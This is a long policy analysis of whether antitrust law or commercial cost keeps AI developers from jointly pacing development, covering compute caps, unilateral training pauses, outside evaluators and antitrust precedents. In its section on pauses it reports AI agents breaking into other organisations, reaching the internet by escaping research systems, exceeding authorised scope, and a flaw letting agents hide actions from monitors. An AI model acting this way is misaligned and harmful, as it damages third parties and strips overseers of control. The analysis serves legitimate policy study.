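The second step of Amodei's September plan is the best-known proposal for limits that stop short of a pause. He wants leading developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He accepts that some of this is legally difficult and would need government help, possibly including an antitrust waiver. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* identifies three things the companies might limit.

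- *Training compute*.
- *Training runs*, meaning their nature and structure. Developers could, for example, agree on how long a run may last before somebody tests the model.
- *AI-driven research*, the use of AI systems to build better ones.

A cap on compute alone would become less effective over time, because better methods get more out of the same chips. If those methods doubled how much training each chip could do every year, a developer under a fixed cap could train as if it had eight times the compute after three years. AI-driven research might speed this up, which is a reason to limit that research too. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei considered a speed limit on AI improving itself barely possible, and compared it to the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles.

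Holland & Knight also describes a limit based on what a model can do. If a model could break into computer systems at a certain rate, for instance, its developer would need specified safety certifications before training it further or releasing it. This is close to Alaga and Schuett's scheme, except that a developer that already had the certifications would not have to stop.

Unlike these proposals, Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) includes a numerical limit that companies could agree to. Each developer would spend no more than 15% of its compute on research that makes models more capable. It would also regularly disclose how it divides its compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In an example reallocation, the share for capability research falls from 64% to 19% and the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly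 estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent disaster and should be used to set up stronger rules.

This kind of cap could cost much less than a pause, at least at first, because a developer with more demand than it can serve would sell the compute it took away from research. Its later models would be weaker than without the cap, but so would its rivals' models. How much each developer loses depends on how the cap is written. Suppose one developer has a million chips and another has 200,000. Under a 15% cap they may use 150,000 and 30,000 chips for capabilities research, so the larger one keeps its fivefold advantage. A fixed limit of 30,000 chips each would leave the smaller developer no worse off than the percentage cap, but would remove the larger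 one's advantage in research compute. The leader would prefer the percentage and developers trying to catch up would prefer the fixed limit, so the companies would disagree about the terms even if no lawyer objected.

Antitrust lawyers would also object, because competitors who agree to do less research are restraining innovation, even if they serve more customers in the meantime. In 2021 the European Commission treated a limit on technical development as a cartel and fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. The two companies had agreed with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the scheme, not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Their cars met the legal standard, and the Commission did not accuse them of fixing prices. AI developers would have a far better motive, but they would also be agreeing not to use technology they could build.

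An auditor's disclosures would reduce cheating but reveal each developer's research strategy. The auditor would also have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research, though the two often use the same experiments. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators the kind of access their employees have. Amodei calls this access the key to verifying any commitment on pace. According to thezvi, the evaluators have not received all of it, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. An antitrust exemption wouldn't remove that commercial obstacle to verification.

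No developers are publicly known to have signed a compute cap. The computing threshold in the EU AI Act comes closest, but a company may exceed it if it meets extra duties. Amodei has now proposed legislation to impose his speed limit, the wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop its successor. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the responsible agency could extend the wait. A statute would remove the antitrust risk and also bind his rivals, so his preference for one fits both explanations. In September he had already described regulating every leading US developer as the most effective way to set the pace.

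### Shared release dates and same-day launches

No developer has publicly proposed a shared release calendar. Musk's response to Amodei's first essay is among the closest to such a proposal. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If several companies did this together, they would need some understanding about when to release them. Musk didn't suggest a date or an agreement.

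Shared disclosure dates are an accepted practice in computer security. In 2017 researchers found serious flaws, later named Spectre and Meltdown, in processors from several manufacturers. Chip makers and software companies kept the flaws secret and planned to announce them together in January 2018, so that repairs would be ready. They withheld information about the flaws while their products stayed on sale, so their agreement did not resemble an output limit. AI developers could coordinate in the same way on disclosing a jailbreak that works on all their models.

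An agreement to hold back the products themselves would be much riskier. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association for conspiring to slow the development of anti-pollution equipment. It alleged, among other things, that they had agreed not to install certain devices before set dates. The companies settled that year without a trial. Because the alleged conspiracy delayed equipment that protected the public, the case shows why enforcers might be reluctant to allow agreements on timing even when the stated purpose is safety.

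Shared release dates would probably cost developers less than a long pause. A developer that knew when its rivals would launch could stop rushing to beat them, and one that was behind would gain time. Only a company with a finished model and a clear lead would lose much. Developers might even profit from the arrangement, so antitrust law is a plausible reason for them not to attempt it. But shared dates would also improve safety less than a long pause, because a common date gives researchers more time only if it is later than the dates the companies would have chosen.

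Companies seem to watch each other's launches. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the same day that Anthropic released Claude. On 5 August 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI released two models whose weights anyone could download. Racing may explain some shared dates, but others would occur by chance. If four developers each made 12 notable releases a year, scattered at random over 250 working days, any two of them would share a date about 12 × 12 / 250 ≈ 0.6 times a year. There are six possible pairs, so the industry would average between three and four same-day launches a year.

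Launches timed around an event that a rival has already announced are better evidence. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on Monday, 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference opened. The conference date had been public for weeks. OpenAI may have had other reasons for choosing that Monday, but drawing attention from Google is an obvious one. This kind of timing suggests companies gain from surprising each other, which a shared calendar would prevent.

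### How much the absence of agreements proves

The public record can't rule out a secret agreement. Companies that broke antitrust law together would have good reason to hide it, and a quiet understanding about training would be hard to spot. As Tech Trenches notes about Anthropic's recent six-week delay, nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. Product launches are easier to follow. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models on 9 November, so there was at least no general halt on releases. Thousands of employees would also have to keep a pause secret, and many of them have publicly asked for a way to slow down and would want to tell people that it had happened.

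More seriously, few of these proposals got far enough for a lawyer to block them, since a lawyer needs some idea of a contract's terms to advise against it. The Future of Life Institute wrote to the companies from outside, the employees wrote to the government, and Amodei published essays. Alaga and Schuett designed a scheme that no group of developers has publicly adopted. Lifland and colleagues drew up their proposals in about a week and called them tentative. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that when people talk about pacing AI, "no one knows what that means."

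Leaders of four developers backed a slower pace in September 2026, so by early December they had also had only about twelve weeks to agree on one. The Frontier Model Forum took 20 months to announce an agreement on sharing threat information, a much easier subject. A signed agreement by then would have been surprising even if the law permitted a joint pause and every company wanted one.

Journalists found out that OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed a contract for testing each other's models, although the companies had announced nothing. No similar report has appeared about a draft agreement to pause development or cap compute, so talks on those subjects have probably not reached the same stage. The lack of leaks is weak evidence, though, because lawyers would insist on greater secrecy for anything so risky.

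Antitrust law could still be the reason that talks never started. An executive who knows the lawyers will object may never ask them, and a safety researcher whose manager has warned against discussing release plans with competitors won't write a proposal that requires it. In these cases there would be no rejected draft or memo from counsel, so a lack of such records wouldn't show whether antitrust law deterred a company or the company never wanted to pause.

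## Cases where legal risk and commercial cost diverge

A developer that pauses its own training may fall behind and lose money, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't apply because the developer has made no agreement with a rival. Several developers paused their own training in 2026. Some also cooperated in ways that helped their business but that antitrust lawyers question. In both kinds of case, avoiding antitrust risk and avoiding commercial cost would lead a developer to act differently. These cases are therefore better evidence of which concern constrains developers than the lack of a joint pause, which either concern could explain.

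### Pauses that companies chose alone

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. This training can be dangerous when the tasks involve hacking or internet tools, because the model can act on real computers before anyone knows how it behaves.

| Step | Trigger | Length | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses RL training of its newest models meant for release (announced 18 August) | Its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July, and signs that its Astra model was unusually good at hacking | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Largest run restarted on 28 August; some smaller ones still on hold on 1 September |
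| Anthropic suspends its riskier RL environments and outside hacking tests (announced 31 August) | Followed its disclosure that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests | Several weeks | Anthropic described the step as temporary |
| Meta delays a Muse model (mentioned by Zuckerberg in mid-September) | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI pauses RL training and internal use of its frontier models (20 September) | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
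| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (reported 28 September) | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Open-ended | Still an example of a held-back model on 18 November |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the August pause. Right after the attack, the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then checked each workload before letting it resume. The two-week pause covered only RL training of the newest models meant for release.

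OpenAI had a separate reason to slow down. On 7 August it announced that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and acknowledged that the company had delayed parts of the release. AFP reported that the rollout began two days later, so the delay lasted weeks rather than months.

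The September pause was shorter, but OpenAI made serious repairs during it. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of how it tasked its own agents with breaking out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training.

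Days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report which concluded that a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But by 1 September, Anthropic had temporarily paused some of its training, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*. The company later delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, Mynavi News reported.

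The August pauses came about two weeks apart, and no agreement between the companies is publicly known. A developer may lawfully decide to slow down after seeing a rival do so. Rivals can therefore get a little of the benefit of a joint pause without agreeing to one, although none can count on the others to stay paused.

### How expensive the pauses were

These pauses support the antitrust explanation only if they were expensive. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure.

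The invented developer from the three-month calculation gives a sense of scale. It earns $5 billion a month, and its new model would add $1 billion a month. If it alone launches two weeks late, it postpones about $0.5 billion in sales. Customers worth 2% of its revenue, or $0.1 billion a month, have left by the end of the delay. Their absence costs about $0.05 billion during the two weeks and another $0.6 billion while they return over the following year. The total is

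$0.5 billion + $0.05 billion + $0.6 billion ≈ $1.2 billion,

or about 2% of a year's revenue.

This is probably too high for either of OpenAI's training pauses, because delaying one part of training may not delay the launch by as much. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably more expensive, because the model was close to release and stayed off the market for at least seven weeks after the news broke. But it was an update to an existing flagship, so it would have added less revenue than an entirely new model.

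OpenAI also accepted a commercial cost that continues after training resumes. Automated monitors now check its most capable models during RL training and in tests that involve tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. A company that cared only about speed would want this rule only if it thought another escape would slow it down more.

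### Liability, stock listings and other reasons to pause

OpenAI had good reasons to pause in August even if it gave no weight to the public's safety. Its agents had broken into another company's systems. If it had not paused and they had done so again, victims could have sued, and prosecutors would have asked why it had ignored the warning. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This legal risk comes from laws on hacking and negligence, and it gives a company a reason to pause.

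The Preparedness Framework added to the pressure because OpenAI had published it as a description of how it would behave. Ignoring it would have risked an FTC deception case.

Customers may also refuse to buy an unsafe product. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that Zuckerberg made this argument when he declined to endorse a coordinated slowdown, saying it gives developers a strong incentive to fix their models' behavior. If he is right, Meta's delay of its Muse model was ordinary quality control and may have had no net cost. Too little is public about the delay to use it as evidence for either explanation.

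Plans to list on the stock market could lead AI developers either to slow down or to hurry. Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially for listings in the summer of 2026, at valuations of $1 trillion or more. As of September, Anthropic planned to list in mid-October, while OpenAI had postponed its listing until 2027, which Altman linked to growing safety concerns. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told Clubic that companies sometimes slow down before a listing when they are unsure whether the market will approve. A second break-in just before a share sale would also have been a disaster. But a listing gives companies a reason to hurry too, because investors pay for growth.

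The pauses have also been useful in Washington. Grande (2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of both companies cited their voluntary pauses while calling for tighter rules.

Even so, the pauses are evidence against the simplest commercial explanation, that developers never give up revenue for safety. They may also suggest that something other than cost kept OpenAI from arranging a joint pause. A pause costs each company less when its rivals stop too, so if OpenAI thought pausing alone for two weeks was worth the loss, a joint pause of the same length should have been even more worthwhile. The obstacle would then be antitrust law or the difficulty of checking on rivals.

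But this argument depends on both pauses bringing the same benefit, *B*. OpenAI stopped because its own systems had failed, and the pause let it repair them. It would have gained much less from a second pause prompted by a failure in somebody else's systems. Anthropic was arguing that month that its own systems gave it no reason to stop. A joint pause requires several companies to see a large benefit at the same time.

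If the chance of seeing these pauses is 90% under the antitrust explanation and 60% under the commercial one, someone who initially gave the antitrust explanation a 50% probability would raise it to 60%. Several of the pauses stem from the same few months of break-ins, so applying this update separately for each pause would be a mistake.

### Embedded outside evaluators

On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI. An embedded evaluator could watch a model as it is developed, instead of testing it at the end.

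Outside review could be expensive for a developer, because reviewers may see research methods that rivals would want and may find faults that delay a release. In October, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research published findings from a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified this.

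Each company can sign with an evaluator without consulting a rival, and having evaluators inside the company does not by itself limit what it sells. The antitrust risk would be close to zero if the two chief executives had not made their pledges in response to each other. AP reports that the consumers suing the companies place most of the alleged coordination on the same day as those pledges, when the executives responded publicly to Amodei's essay. The suit is about slowing down, not evaluators, but a plaintiff could use one public exchange as background for the other.

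According to Stan, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust waiver. He could have kept quiet until his lawyers were comfortable, so his statement is mild evidence that fear of antitrust law influences the companies less than the antitrust explanation requires. The evidence is only mild because nobody had sued yet, and supporting an idea in public is much easier than signing a contract.

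The pledges fit the antitrust explanation, since both companies offered something expensive that they could do alone. What the companies have delivered fits it less well, because thezvi reports that they have held back some of the promised access, partly for commercial reasons. Unless they provide all of it, the pledges are weak evidence for either explanation.

### The pause promise that Anthropic gave up

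In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for its own models. In that version, Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, with no exception for a close commercial race.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. According to Semafor and Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It would instead publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models.

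Antitrust law did not require this change, and Anthropic had maintained the promise for more than two years without legal trouble. The new condition directly concerns competition, since Anthropic can stop without losing its lead if it is far ahead, but not if a rival is close behind.

The change was less abrupt than it looks, because a version from October 2024 already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had reached the same level of danger without them.

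Anthropic could also have had a sincere safety reason. It argued in June that a lone pause mostly changes who is in the lead, and that the new leader may be less careful. On that view, the *B* of pausing alone is close to zero, and commercial cost hardly matters. But the same policy would suit a company that did not want to lose customers, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart.

Either way, the case is fairly strong evidence that competition, not antitrust law, rules out an open-ended pause by one company. It is much weaker evidence about a joint pause, which would keep Anthropic's rivals from overtaking it. Later in the year, Anthropic suspended some training for several weeks and postponed its next large run for at least six weeks, and the new policy's condition about leads did not prevent either step. The company seems willing to accept a delay of known length but not to promise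 in advance a delay that might never end.

### Sharing signs that rivals are copying models

AI developers have a business reason to cooperate against copying. In distillation, a company trains its own model on a better model's answers, which is much cheaper than developing one from scratch. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that the three American companies were sharing information to detect Chinese competitors doing this without permission. They shared it through the Frontier Model Forum, which they also use to exchange safety information.

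Distillation threatens AI developers' business. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation that began by early July. The operators manipulated their exchanges with OpenAI's models to extract the reasoning that the company withholds from customers, which can help others reproduce a model's capabilities.

This sharing carries more legal risk than sharing information about ordinary hacking. The 2015 cybersecurity law exempts companies that share signs of a cyber threat, but its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. A copier who pays for an account and asks many questions may be violating only those terms. The risk also depends on how the companies use the information. If OpenAI describes a suspicious pattern of questions and each company searches its own records for it, the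 exchange resembles other sharing of threat data. If the three companies circulate suspects' names and agree not to serve them, a court could call it a group boycott, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone.

Antitrust law seems to have limited the sharing, since Hindustan Times linked its narrow scope to uncertainty about antitrust guidance. Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter for its report of the collaboration. These accounts are not public statements from the companies' lawyers, and companies that want clearer law have an interest in telling reporters that the current law is a nuisance.

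If the report is accurate, though, it is among the best evidence for the antitrust explanation. Sharing signs of copying protects the companies' revenue, so *C* is zero or negative, and they had a commercial reason to share more. Antitrust uncertainty is a plausible reason they didn't. They may also have wanted to protect customers' privacy or hide how their own detection works, which would have limited the exchange even without antitrust concerns.

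Despite the legal doubts, the companies went ahead with sharing because it was good for business, as the bolder version of the commercial explanation predicts. Together, these facts suggest that antitrust risk can narrow cooperation but that a strong enough commercial interest can outweigh it. Companies have no such interest in a joint pause, unless they expect to profit from it as a cartel would.

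### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic feared that criminals would use it. The company instead gave access to selected organisations, under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems first.

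ITPro's *Anthropic is worried hackers could abuse its Claude Mythos AI model* lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. In June, Anthropic added 150 partners in energy, water, health and other fields across more than 15 countries, according to Boursorama's *IA : Anthropic rend son moteur ultra-performant Mythos accessible à l’UE*.

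Glasswing also served Anthropic's business. The company offered up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world’s software, and Anthropic’s mythology* suggests that scarcity would support premium prices. Amazon and Google, both partners, own stakes in Anthropic. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that holdings like these align the companies' interests even without an agreement.

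Madhavi Singh warned in ProMarket, a competition policy publication at the University of Chicago, that the project could violate Section 1. She considers it plainly a joint activity, which satisfies the requirement of an agreement. The partners exchange technical information and best practices, and the Justice Department has taken the view that exchanging information can be illegal even without price fixing. The partners also get a head start, because Google can repair its browser while smaller rivals wait, and CrowdStrike can use a tool that competing security firms lack. Singh argues that a court could treat this as a concerted refusal to deal, possibly under the per se rule.

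She is also suspicious of the safety motive. In 2019, OpenAI called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release. It then released the model in stages, and the large-scale harm it had feared did not occur.

Anthropic's best reply would be that it alone decides who gets its model. In *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), the Supreme Court recognised a manufacturer's right to choose its customers. Selling to only a few customers is not enough to make a group boycott, and there is no public evidence that the partners had a say in whom Anthropic left out. The rule that partners may use the model only for defensive work looks like an ancillary restraint, because Anthropic would not have given them the model without that rule. Repairs to a browser or an operating system also protect everyone who uses it, including the customers of companies outside the project, and Anthropic promised to share what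 it learned with the rest of the industry.

This reply is mostly persuasive, but *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) weakens it. The Supreme Court held in that case that shutting a company out of a joint venture is not automatically illegal, but may be if the venture controls something its rivals need in order to compete. For a few months, a small security firm might have needed Mythos to compete. The longer access stayed exclusive, the stronger that firm's complaint would have been, so adding partners in June probably reduced the antitrust risk.

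Singh thinks Anthropic should have asked the Justice Department for a business review letter. The department could have examined how long access would stay exclusive and how the partners would keep the model out of their commercial work. During the pandemic, it quickly answered similar requests from medical suppliers that wanted to coordinate. No such letter for Glasswing is publicly known. If the antitrust explanation were right about how much influence antitrust lawyers have over safety cooperation, a project with so many large competitors would probably have sought this protection.

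Glasswing is therefore weak evidence for the commercial explanation. Anthropic's lawyers may have thought the project so clearly lawful that a letter would waste time, and the flaws were urgent. Anthropic also gave up broad sales of Mythos, its strongest model, for a while, which a company interested only in revenue might not have done.

### The no-poaching agreements of 2010

Antitrust cases outside AI show what companies do when an agreement is clearly both risky and profitable. In September 2010 the US Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements in which pairs of the companies promised not to make unsolicited job approaches ("cold calls") to each other's employees. This kept pay down, because engineers who didn't hear of better offers couldn't use them to ask for a raise.

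The companies had real joint projects, and a narrow promise not to poach the people working on them might have been lawful as an ancillary restraint. But the promises covered employees in every job and location and had no end date. The companies settled the government's case without admitting they had broken the law. Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel later paid $415 million to settle a class action by their employees.

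Emails from the class action suggest that some executives knew the risk. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, wrote that he preferred to share the company's do-not-call list verbally to avoid a paper trail that could lead to a lawsuit. The companies changed how they communicated because of lawyers' likely objections, but they kept the agreements.

Hiring agreements between companies support the stronger commercial explanation, that companies accept legal risk when cooperation is profitable. But two companies can keep such an agreement secret for years, which lowers its antitrust risk. A joint pause would be much harder to hide, because its members would have to prove to each other that they had stopped, and most of its supporters want it to be public. Lawyers who fail to prevent a secret hiring agreement could therefore still stop a company from joining a pause.

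Court records are also subject to selection bias. They include only agreements that companies made, so they can't show how many others lawyers talked companies out of.

### The carmakers that agreed not to compete on clean exhaust

The European Commission's 2021 decision against Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler is closer to AI safety, because the companies agreed on how well to protect the public. Diesel cars can clean their exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. A larger tank allows more thorough cleaning but takes up space, and drivers may dislike refilling it often. The carmakers met for more than five years to discuss the technology, and they promised each other not to clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. As part of that promise, they agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car could travel between refills.

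The agreement saved the carmakers money and let them avoid competing over who had the cleanest car, so *C* was negative. They went ahead despite the antitrust risk, which again favors the commercial explanation.

But the carmakers may not have seen much risk. The Commission had never before punished a cartel that restricted only technical development, and it reduced the fines by 20% for that reason. If the companies' lawyers thought the meetings were ordinary engineering cooperation, the case shows only how companies behave when they believe *L* is small. It is therefore weaker evidence than the no-poaching case, in which at least one chief executive worried about being sued.

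AI developers now know about the decision against the carmakers, and it could make them more cautious. Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and former senior antitrust official, told Clubic that a collective agreement not to deploy safety measures could expose AI developers to similar accusations. Suppose several developers agree on a minimum safety test. This is a common standard as long as each remains free to test more strictly, but they repeat the carmakers' offence if they also assure each other that nobody will do more than the minimum.

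The Commission told the carmakers that they could lawfully standardise the AdBlue filler neck, discuss quality standards for the fluid and jointly develop software for dosing it. The engineers could have continued most of their work if they had left out the promise to do no more than the law required.

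## Changes in the law, waiver requests and the 2026 lawsuit

In April 2000, the FTC and the US Justice Department published guidelines on how competitors may collaborate. The agencies withdrew them on 11 December 2024 without a replacement. This made the law harder to interpret but did not change how much a developer would lose in sales by taking any safety step. If antitrust risk discourages developers from working together, cooperation should have declined after the withdrawal.

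### Cooperation before and after the withdrawal

The FTC's commissioners voted three to two to withdraw the guidelines. The majority thought the guidelines were out of date and told companies to rely on statutes and court decisions. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the commission, voted against withdrawing them. In early 2026 the two agencies opened a public inquiry into what new guidelines should contain.

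The table lists the main safety arrangements that leading developers are known to have made with each other without a government as broker.

| Date | Arrangement | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The Frontier Model Forum's founders announce the AI Safety Fund | In force |
| February 2024 | Twenty technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promise to fight deceptive AI content in elections | In force |
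| July 2024 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others found the Coalition for Secure AI to share security methods | In force |
| March 2025 | Forum members announce their information-sharing agreement | Withdrawn |
| June to August 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models and publish the results | Withdrawn |
| April 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly share signs that rivals are copying their models | Withdrawn, inquiry begun |
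| By September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind hold safety talks | Withdrawn, inquiry begun |

Cooperation did not visibly fall after the guidelines were withdrawn. The Forum announced its agreement 15 weeks later, and the tests that summer went deeper than anything the companies had done while the guidelines were in force. But the Forum's lawyers had done most of their work on the agreement before December 2024, so the announcement date overstates how much cooperation took place after the withdrawal.

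A short calculation shows how little the dates can prove. In the fourteen months before the withdrawal there were three arrangements, and in the fourteen months after it there were two. Suppose the withdrawal had no effect, so that each of the five was equally likely to fall on either side. There are ten ways to choose which two came later, and the chance of a three-two split is

10 × (1/2)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 31%.

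Now suppose the withdrawal cut the rate of new arrangements in half. Each of the five then had a one-in-three chance of coming later, and the chance of the same split is

10 × (1/3)<sup>2</sup> × (2/3)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 33%.

The two numbers are almost equal, so the count can't show whether the withdrawal was harmless or halved cooperation. Models also became more capable over this period, which gave developers more reason to cooperate regardless of the guidelines.

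The withdrawal also changed less than it might seem. In the guidelines, the agencies had promised that they would normally leave a collaboration alone if its members together held no more than 20% of the market, a limit the leading AI developers would have struggled to meet. Another promise covered joint research if at least three independent rivals could do similar work. Neither applied to agreements that courts condemn per se, so the guidelines had not protected developers considering a joint pause. In 2023, enforcers had also withdrawn some older advice on exchanging information. The FTC did so twelve days before the Forum's launch.

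Congress let the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lapse at the end of September 2025, and for about six weeks companies sharing threat data lost the Act's exemption from antitrust liability. The lapse was another test of whether antitrust risk deters sharing, but the Forum publishes no figures that would show whether its members shared less in those weeks.

### The television networks' exemption

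Television is a better test of what an exemption does, because Congress gave American broadcasters one. In the 1980s Senator Paul Simon wanted the networks to agree to limit violence in their programmes, and they replied that antitrust law prevented them from discussing it. They had some reason to worry, because in 1982 a court had held one of their trade association's advertising limits illegal per se, and the association then abandoned its entire code, including the parts on programme content.

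In December 1990, Congress passed a three-year antitrust exemption that let broadcasters meet and draw up voluntary guidelines on violence. ABC, CBS and NBC took two years to publish joint guidelines, which resembled the standards each network already had. They did not agree on warnings to parents until the summer of 1993, when members of Congress were threatening to regulate them.

This is close to what the commercial explanation predicts for AI, which is that companies given a waiver would hold meetings and issue declarations but change their products little. The exemption still mattered, because without it the networks might not have agreed even on the warnings. Network executives also doubted that their programmes did much harm, whereas several heads of AI companies say publicly that their technology could be catastrophic. An exemption might therefore have more effect in AI.

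### Whether a waiver was needed to start talking

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated discussions between developers "or at least" enabled them. AP reports that he thought the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver before starting work. On 15 September, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said he saw no need for a waiver for the company's existing safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

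Miller, Altman and Lehane were probably talking about different things rather than flatly disagreeing about the law. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, understands Amodei's waiver as permission for rivals to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Altman, after promising to match Anthropic's outside evaluators, was describing how companies could give the public confidence in their safety work. Lehane compared the three-company talks to the way airlines help each other with safety, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. Airlines exchange reports of near misses, but they are not allowed to agree on how many flights to run.

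All three could therefore be right. Developers do not need a waiver to tell each other how a model escaped its test environment, but they have good reason to want one before discussing how long each should wait to train the next model. Amodei's phrase "safety conversations" covers both kinds of discussion, which made it easy for critics to respond as if he had asked permission to share information about incidents.

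Anthropic had also joined the three-company talks weeks before its chief executive asked for a waiver, so it evidently did not think it needed one for every conversation with a rival. It wanted either protection for something riskier than the existing talks or more reassurance about talks it was willing to hold anyway. Outsiders know little about the content of the talks. Business Today links them to the planned industry standards body and reports that Altman told employees the companies would have to create that body without relying on the US government to lead. Setting common standards carries more antitrust risk than sharing threat data, so OpenAI was apparently prepared to accept some risk.

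The term "waiver" is also misleading, because the Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue but can't cancel a statute. Mondaq gives the example of an FTC policy statement of January 2025 on workers who organise. The commission could explain how it read an exemption that Congress had already written, but it couldn't create a new one. To get what Amodei described, with protection against private suits, developers would need Congress to act or the president to use a power that Congress has already granted, such as section 708.

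The request seems to have broadened since September. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for conversations, but on 7 October Koenig described companies seeking a "broad exemption" to pursue a coordinated slowdown. Different companies may have made different requests, or the reporter may have used a looser word. If developers did ask for protection for the slowdown itself, they had finally named the kind of cooperation most clearly at risk under existing law.

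### The business review letter nobody is known to have requested

A developer that fears antitrust law can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which is much easier to get than a new statute. In October 2014 the department told CyberPoint, a security company, that it did not intend to challenge a platform on which businesses would share anonymous reports of cyberattacks. AI developers could request a similar letter for a platform on which they would share reports of dangerous model behaviour.

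No AI developer is publicly known to have requested such a letter for safety cooperation. On 17 September Woodward, the department's antitrust chief, said that none of the leading developers had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil. That was five days after Amodei's essay, but the three companies had been talking for weeks and Anthropic had wanted clearer law since 2024. A company whose lawyers were blocking an urgent safety project would probably have asked for one sooner. Woodward's remark is now out of date, because the companies had approached federal regulators by 7 October, but they approached them about a broad exemption and not to request a letter about a specific plan.

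A request could still be pending, since the department normally publishes requests only when it answers them. There are also legitimate reasons not to make one.

The main reason is that a letter doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The consumers who accuse four developers of an illegal slowdown sued one day after Woodward offered a meeting, and a letter could not have stopped them. The department also considers only proposed conduct, so companies can't use the procedure to clear talks already under way. And competitors have to discuss a plan before they can draft a joint request, which may be what worries their lawyers.

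The Forum or an outside evaluator could solve that last difficulty by applying in its own name on behalf of AI developers, as CyberPoint did for the platform it ran. A favorable letter could also help in court, since judges may find agency guidance persuasive even though it doesn't bind them, according to Mondaq. The department has not brought criminal charges, according to its rules, over conduct that a company had fully disclosed and that the department had said it would not challenge. An executive worried about prison would value that record more than protection from another civil suit.

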